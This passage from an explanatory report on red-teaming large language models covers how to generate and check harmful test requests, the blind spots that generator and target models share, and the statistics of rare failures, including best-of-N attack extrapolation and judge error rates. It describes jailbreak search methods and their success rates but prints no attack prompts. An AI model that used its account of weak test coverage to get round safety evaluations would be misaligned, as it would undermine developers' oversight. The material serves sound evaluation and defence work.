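Wei and colleagues tested the measures by adding harmless prompts to sets of harmful ones. Older measures, which track how many of a model's neurons become active, rose by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another. The new measures rose by less than 1% on the first benchmark. However, the 100 starting prompts determine which directions count, so a harm unlike any of them might add nothing to the score. This is a serious drawback when looking for unlisted harms. Wei and colleagues also want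 the measures to rise more for prompts that the model answers than for those it refuses, so the score reflects both the model's weaknesses and the breadth of the test.

### Checking generated requests

Evaluators have to check that generated requests are harmful, distinct and plausible before counting them. To judge harm, they could follow the procedure in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). Annotators saw only the prompt, wrote one sentence about what the user seemed to want and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Requests given either of the two middle ratings are ambiguous, and evaluators could report results for them separately.

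Comparing the one-sentence descriptions instead of the prompts can also help evaluators check that requests are distinct. *MMJailBench* did something similar with its 272 intents, using embeddings to find similar pairs and people to remove near-duplicates. Relying on embeddings alone would be risky, because two descriptions can differ by only one word and still describe different harms.

Plausibility is harder to judge. If reviewers accept only typical messages, they will exclude the unusual requests the test is meant to find. They would do better to ask whether they can describe someone who would want the answer and could use it. Some cells in the 400-cell design may have no such person, and the evaluator should remove them before calculating the share of cells filled.

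These checks reject many candidates. If 90% of generated requests are harmful, 80% are distinct and 70% are plausible, and these properties are independent, about half pass all three checks. With five candidates for each of the 100 pairwise cells, about three cells would be left empty. In practice, the failures would probably cluster in the most unusual cells, where generators have the fewest examples to imitate, so an expert may need to write those requests by hand.

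### Blind spots shared by models

If the model that generates the test requests and the model being tested learned from similar data, they may fail to recognise the same harms. Suppose the tested model fails to recognise 100 of 1,000 harms. A generator that misses a random 10% of harms would still produce requests for about 90 of those 100. But if the generator misses 80 of those 100, the test can find at most 20 failures, and the tested model will look much safer than it is.

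Some of these experiments used closely related models for several roles. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Llama 2 70B wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and a smaller Llama 2 was one of the targets. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Google's Gemma 3 wrote the prompts, but the target and the judge both came from Meta's Llama family. If Llama models fail to detect some kind of harm, the target could give a harmful answer and the judge could rate it safe. Neither paper measured how often this happened.

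Using several unrelated generators should help, and the choice of generator matters. With Hu and colleagues' method, attacks written by Gemma 3 27B succeeded against Claude 3.5 on 96% of HarmBench requests, while those written by the older Vicuna 13B succeeded on 30.5%. HarmBench supplied the harms in that test, so the gap reflects the generators' skill at attacking. A generator that attacks poorly can therefore make a model look safe even if the generator has no blind spots.

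Generators may also refuse to write harmful requests, which is presumably why Lu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. Removing refusals doesn't teach a model about harms it has never learned to recognise. An evaluator can check for such gaps by collecting unusual harms from people and counting how many the generator produces without being shown them.

### Real conversations and experts

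Records of real conversations can contain harmful requests that neither a policy's writers nor a model thought of, such as the gambling requests Sangfor found in the bank's traffic. An evaluator with access to such records could remove personal details, discard near-duplicates, describe each remaining request in one sentence and group the descriptions. Groups that fit no existing category are worth reading first.

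Evaluators who search only the messages that a safety filter has flagged will mostly find harms the filter already recognises. Messages that the filter passed are more useful, especially those unlike its training examples, but people have to read them and nearly all will be harmless. Users also avoid asking for things they expect a model to refuse, so a harm's absence from the records is weak evidence that nobody wants help with it. Outside researchers rarely have access to the conversations users have with a developer's model.

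Experts can describe harms that rarely appear in policies or conversations. A fraud investigator, a toxicologist and someone who works with victims of domestic abuse would each know of methods that a general list omits. They will probably contribute more if evaluators ask what they have seen in their work before showing them the existing categories.

Experts are also better at judging whether a specialised answer is harmful. When *Rainbow Teaming* searched for cyberattack prompts, the automatic judge counted all of them as successful against each of four models. Human experts confirmed 92% to 94% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones. Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for technical subjects and for requests on which other reviewers disagree. Their knowledge also has gaps, since an investigator mostly learns about schemes that somebody detected.

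## What can a finite test say about rare failures?

Most test sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular models answer billions a day. A test that finds no failures can still give an upper bound on the failure rate, provided that the evaluator drew the requests at random from the population of interest. Tests of harmful requests seldom meet that condition. Also, when failures are very rare, the number of responses the judge mislabels can exceed the number of actual failures.

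### No failures in 300 requests

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n random, independent requests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. The test result is consistent with a true rate of zero or of nearly one in 100.

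Whether that is good enough depends on how rare a failure has to be before it stops mattering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test would find nothing even though the model does fail:

| True failure rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
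| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on AdvBench's 520 requests would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass about 95% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 requests for each model. With 520 requests, the chance is 23%.

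These calculations assume that every request is a separate piece of evidence. If requests come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 300 requests in groups of 25 with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 88, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. AdvBench has about 58 distinct behaviours, so if near-copies always got the same result, a run with no failures would bound the failure rate at about 5% instead of 0.6%.

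The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random candidates for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of candidates that are universal jailbreaks. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, a rate that low could still leave about 300,000 of them. The bound doesn't apply to techniques outside the pool, or to an expert who chooses components instead of combining them at random.

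Trials are harder to count in human red-teaming. Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each message in light of the last answer. In Anthropic's first large test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak. If they all worked separately and tried equally hard, the upper bound on a similar person's chance of success is about 1.6%, which would still allow about 16 successes among 1,000 such people.

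A failed attempt by skilled testers to break a model can still be stronger evidence of its robustness than hundreds of clean benchmark results. Suppose the testers would break 90% of weak models but only 10% of strong ones. Their failure is nine times as likely with a strong model as with a weak one. If they would instead break 85% of strong models, their failure is only 1.5 times as likely. An evaluator can estimate how often the testers break weak models by having them attack a model known to be vulnerable, but Kaur finds that developers rarely report such a check.

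All these bounds apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real misuse. Without evidence of that resemblance, a benchmark result with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

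### Sampling rare categories on purpose

A random sample of harmful requests will contain very few from a rare category. An evaluator can sample each category separately instead, then weight the results by how common the categories are. If W is a category's share of harmful requests, n the number tested and p the observed failure rate, the overall estimate and its standard error are

P = Σ W · p and SE = √(Σ W² · p(1 − p) / n).

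In this invented example, the evaluator tests 300 requests from each of three categories:

| Category | Share of harmful requests | Failures in 300 tests | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 6 | 2% | 1.80 points |
| Less common | 9.5% | 15 | 5% | 0.48 points |
| Rare | 0.5% | 60 | 20% | 0.10 points |

The overall rate is about 2.4%. Pooling the 900 results without weights would give 9%, nearly four times as much. A simple random sample of 900 requests would include only four or five from the rare category. About 41% of such samples would contain no failures from that category.

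Sampling the rare category more heavily makes the overall figure less precise. Its standard error is 0.74 points here, compared with 0.51 for a simple random sample of the same size, because the evaluator has used two thirds of the tests on a tenth of the requests. This loss of precision is worth accepting if the rare category contains the worst harms.

Weights can also change how much an attack seems to matter. Suppose that 60% of the harmful requests a product receives concern sexual content, 30% privacy and 10% violent crimes. At the rates Maple and colleagues report for these hazards, the attack would raise the proportion of unsafe answers from 17.7% to 18.4%. If sexual content and violent crimes swapped shares, it would raise the proportion from 8.3% to 17.9%.

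Reweighting corrects only the mix of categories. The requests within each category must still be a random sample of that category, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not. The evaluator also has to know each category's share, which outsiders usually don't.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Sampling by category can't reveal a category that nobody has listed. But the number of types that turn up only once gives some idea of how much is missing. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n random draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw is of an unseen type is

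M = f₁ / n.

Suppose an evaluator samples 500 harmful requests from a model's traffic and sorts them by type, and 60 belong to types that appear only once. About 12% of further requests should then be of types not in the sample. This is because a request removed at random from the 500 has a 60 in 500 chance of being the only one of its type, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 499.

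The estimate can be fairly rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 500 draws and 95% confidence, this comes to 23 percentage points, so the guaranteed range is 0% to 35%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible population, so the error will usually be smaller. Guaranteeing an error of at most five points would take about 10,000 draws.

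Good–Turing estimates a share of requests, not a number of types. The missing 12% could consist of ten types or 10,000. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new types will appear if the evaluator draws t times as many requests again:

U = −Σ (−t)ᵏ · fₖ,

where fₖ is the number of types seen exactly k times. It works well when the new sample is no larger than the old one but can become unstable beyond that. If t is 3, a single type seen ten times changes the prediction by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

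A finite test can also bound how common a single unseen type could be. If a type named in advance doesn't appear in 500 draws, the rule of 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its share. But the evaluator doesn't know which types are missing, so the bound has to hold for all types at once. At most 1/p types can each have a share of p or more, and allowing for that many chances to miss one raises the bound to about 1.4%.

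One example of a type is also too few to test it properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper about machine-learning systems in general, extends Good–Turing to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times. An evaluator who wanted at least 30 examples of each type of harmful request before trusting a result would probably find far more than 12% of the traffic insufficiently tested.

The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides requests into types. With a dozen broad categories, each would probably appear many times among 500 requests, and the estimate would be 0%. If every wording counted as its own type, the estimate would be close to 100%.

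Red-teaming samples cause a worse problem because they aren't independent draws from one fixed population, which Good–Turing requires. Testers who find a weakness write more requests like the one that worked. If they add 500 variations on a type already in the sample, the estimate falls from 12% to 6%, even though they have learned nothing about the missing types. Removing duplicates raises the estimate, which reaches 100% when only one request of each type is left. Generated sets also reflect quotas and the generator's habits, and testers change their targets as developers fix the weaknesses that testers find.

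Good–Turing therefore suits a random sample of real conversations much better than a red team's collection. Even for a random sample, it applies only to the harmful requests that the evaluator recognises, over the period sampled.

### Rare requests and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few people send the request, or because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to it. The two can produce identical averages. Suppose model A always answers one request in 100 and always refuses the others, while model B answers every request 1% of the time:

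| | Success with one try per request | Requests answered at least once in 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 98% |

Finding model A's weakness takes more requests, while finding model B's takes more answers to each request. The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison criticised in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The comparison allowed its own method 392 answers per request and a rival method only one, so the success rates it reported, 89% and 31%, don't show which method was better.

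Reports often don't make clear whether a rate counts prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reports four harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

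In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran four existing attacks against four small open models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests, and compared results from one answer with results from 50. For the 2023 string search, success rose from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 3 1B. Gemma therefore looked safer than Llama after one answer but less safe after 50. On a version of Llama 3 with a strong defence, success rose from 3% to 11%.

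More tries can only raise such a figure, so the direction of these changes is expected. Their size, however, makes many published comparisons doubtful, because the papers that Beyer and colleagues list count anywhere from one to 10,000 tries per request.

Trying 10,000 times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer tries. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and estimate how these chances vary across the test set. If S(n) is the share of requests broken within n tries, the predicted share within a larger number N is

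S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] · (n/N)^α.

α is small when an attack has a near-zero chance of success on many requests. If an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 tries, the predicted share for 1,000 tries is 84% when α is 0.4 and 68% when it is 0.1. The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of tries grows. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack that was weaker on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

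The method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests. The formula implies that every request will eventually succeed, since S(N) approaches 100% as N grows. If a model would never answer some requests, extrapolating far enough will overstate the risk.

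### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test was too small to show. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful behaviour. Even if every answer in a test was safe, the result is more worrying when the riskiest request had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer than when it had a one in a billion chance.

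They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. If p is a request's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p).

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many populations, the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In the following made-up example, an evaluator has tested 1,000 requests:

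| Riskiest request among | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

On this line, the logarithm of the odds against a harmful answer falls by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and 1.8. A weakness that barely showed up in the test would become a practical problem at 100,000 requests.

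The main experiment tested two Claude models from 2024, and their versions without safety training, on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests per substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

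Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could use the method to decide what to investigate first, but would be unwise to treat a single forecast as a safety margin.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would have more than a 50% chance of working.

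The method assumes that future requests will come from the same population as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past use or a small beta test, but they did not study changes in the population or attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to a billion, a millionfold increase, would go far beyond that.

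### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Suppose a model gives ten harmful answers in 10,000. A judge that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms. The reported failure rate is then 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and 91% of the flagged answers are harmless. If the developer halves the number of harmful answers, the number of flagged answers falls from about 110 to 105, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

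In general, if a judge catches a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the rate it reports will on average be

observed rate = t · p + f · (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can distort comparisons. In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but its mistakes lean in different directions. It reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

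An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the equation for p, but at low rates a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the observed rate is 1.1% and the judge catches every harmful answer, the estimate is 0.2% if f is 0.9%, 0.1% if f is 1.0% and zero if f is 1.1%. To measure f with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 40,000 harmless answers. Timm and colleagues checked their judge on 600 labelled answers in total, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks. With such a judge, an attack that never worked would score about 2%. An error of that size makes little difference when the threshold is 75%, but it rules out measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000.

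Repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of requests will have at least one false alarm after 50 safe answers. Some of the apparent gain from extra tries may therefore come from the judge's errors. Poorly chosen requests also inflate the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests from an earlier study 50 times each and got an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% reported in that study for its best jailbreak. But some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

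The practical remedy is to have people read every answer the judge flags. In the first example, they would read 110 answers and find the ten harmful ones. Finding what the judge missed is much harder. If reviewers also read 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge had passed and found none harmful, up to 1% of the 9,890 passed answers, or about 99, could still be harmful. That is about ten times as many as the judge caught.

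### Attackers choose their requests

An average failure rate is a reasonable guide to how often ordinary users accidentally get harmful answers, but not to how often an attacker who needs particular answers succeeds. If a model always answers ten requests out of 10,000 and refuses the rest, its failure rate is 0.1%, but anyone who wants one of those ten answers gets it every time.

Attackers usually have a fixed goal but can vary how they ask for it. If the upper bound on the share of candidate attacks that work is 0.3%, about one in 330 could still work. At that rate, someone who could test candidates automatically would need about 330 attempts on average to find one, unless the developer noticed and blocked them first. Once found, the attack can be shared, so its rarity no longer offers protection.

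For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is the success of the best attack found for each harmful intent within a stated budget. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for the best attack can find failures so contrived that they would never come up in use, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. An evaluator who reports both the average and the best attack lets readers judge accidental and deliberate harm separately.

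### What a coverage report should state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None gave enough information to allow for similar requests. The following list draws on Kaur's reporting template and the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues:

- **Population:** which harmful intents the result covers, how the evaluator chose the requests, and what weight each category received.
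- **System:** the model version, test date and active filters.
- **Attack:** whether it was fixed or adaptive, which requests its makers used to build it, and how many candidates they tried.
- **Trials:** whether a trial is a request, an answer or a whole campaign, how many there were, and how many remain after allowing for near-copies.
- **Tries:** the number of answers sampled per request and the rule for counting a success.
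- **Results:** exact counts for each category with confidence intervals, including upper bounds where there were no failures.
- **Comparisons:** results for plain requests and harmless requests, and for the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable.
- **Judge:** its definition of harm, and its rates of misses and false alarms for each model, attack and category.
- **Worst cases:** the intents with the highest success rates and the best attack found for each.
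- **Gaps:** the estimated share of unseen types if the sample was random, and the categories with too few requests to support a conclusion.
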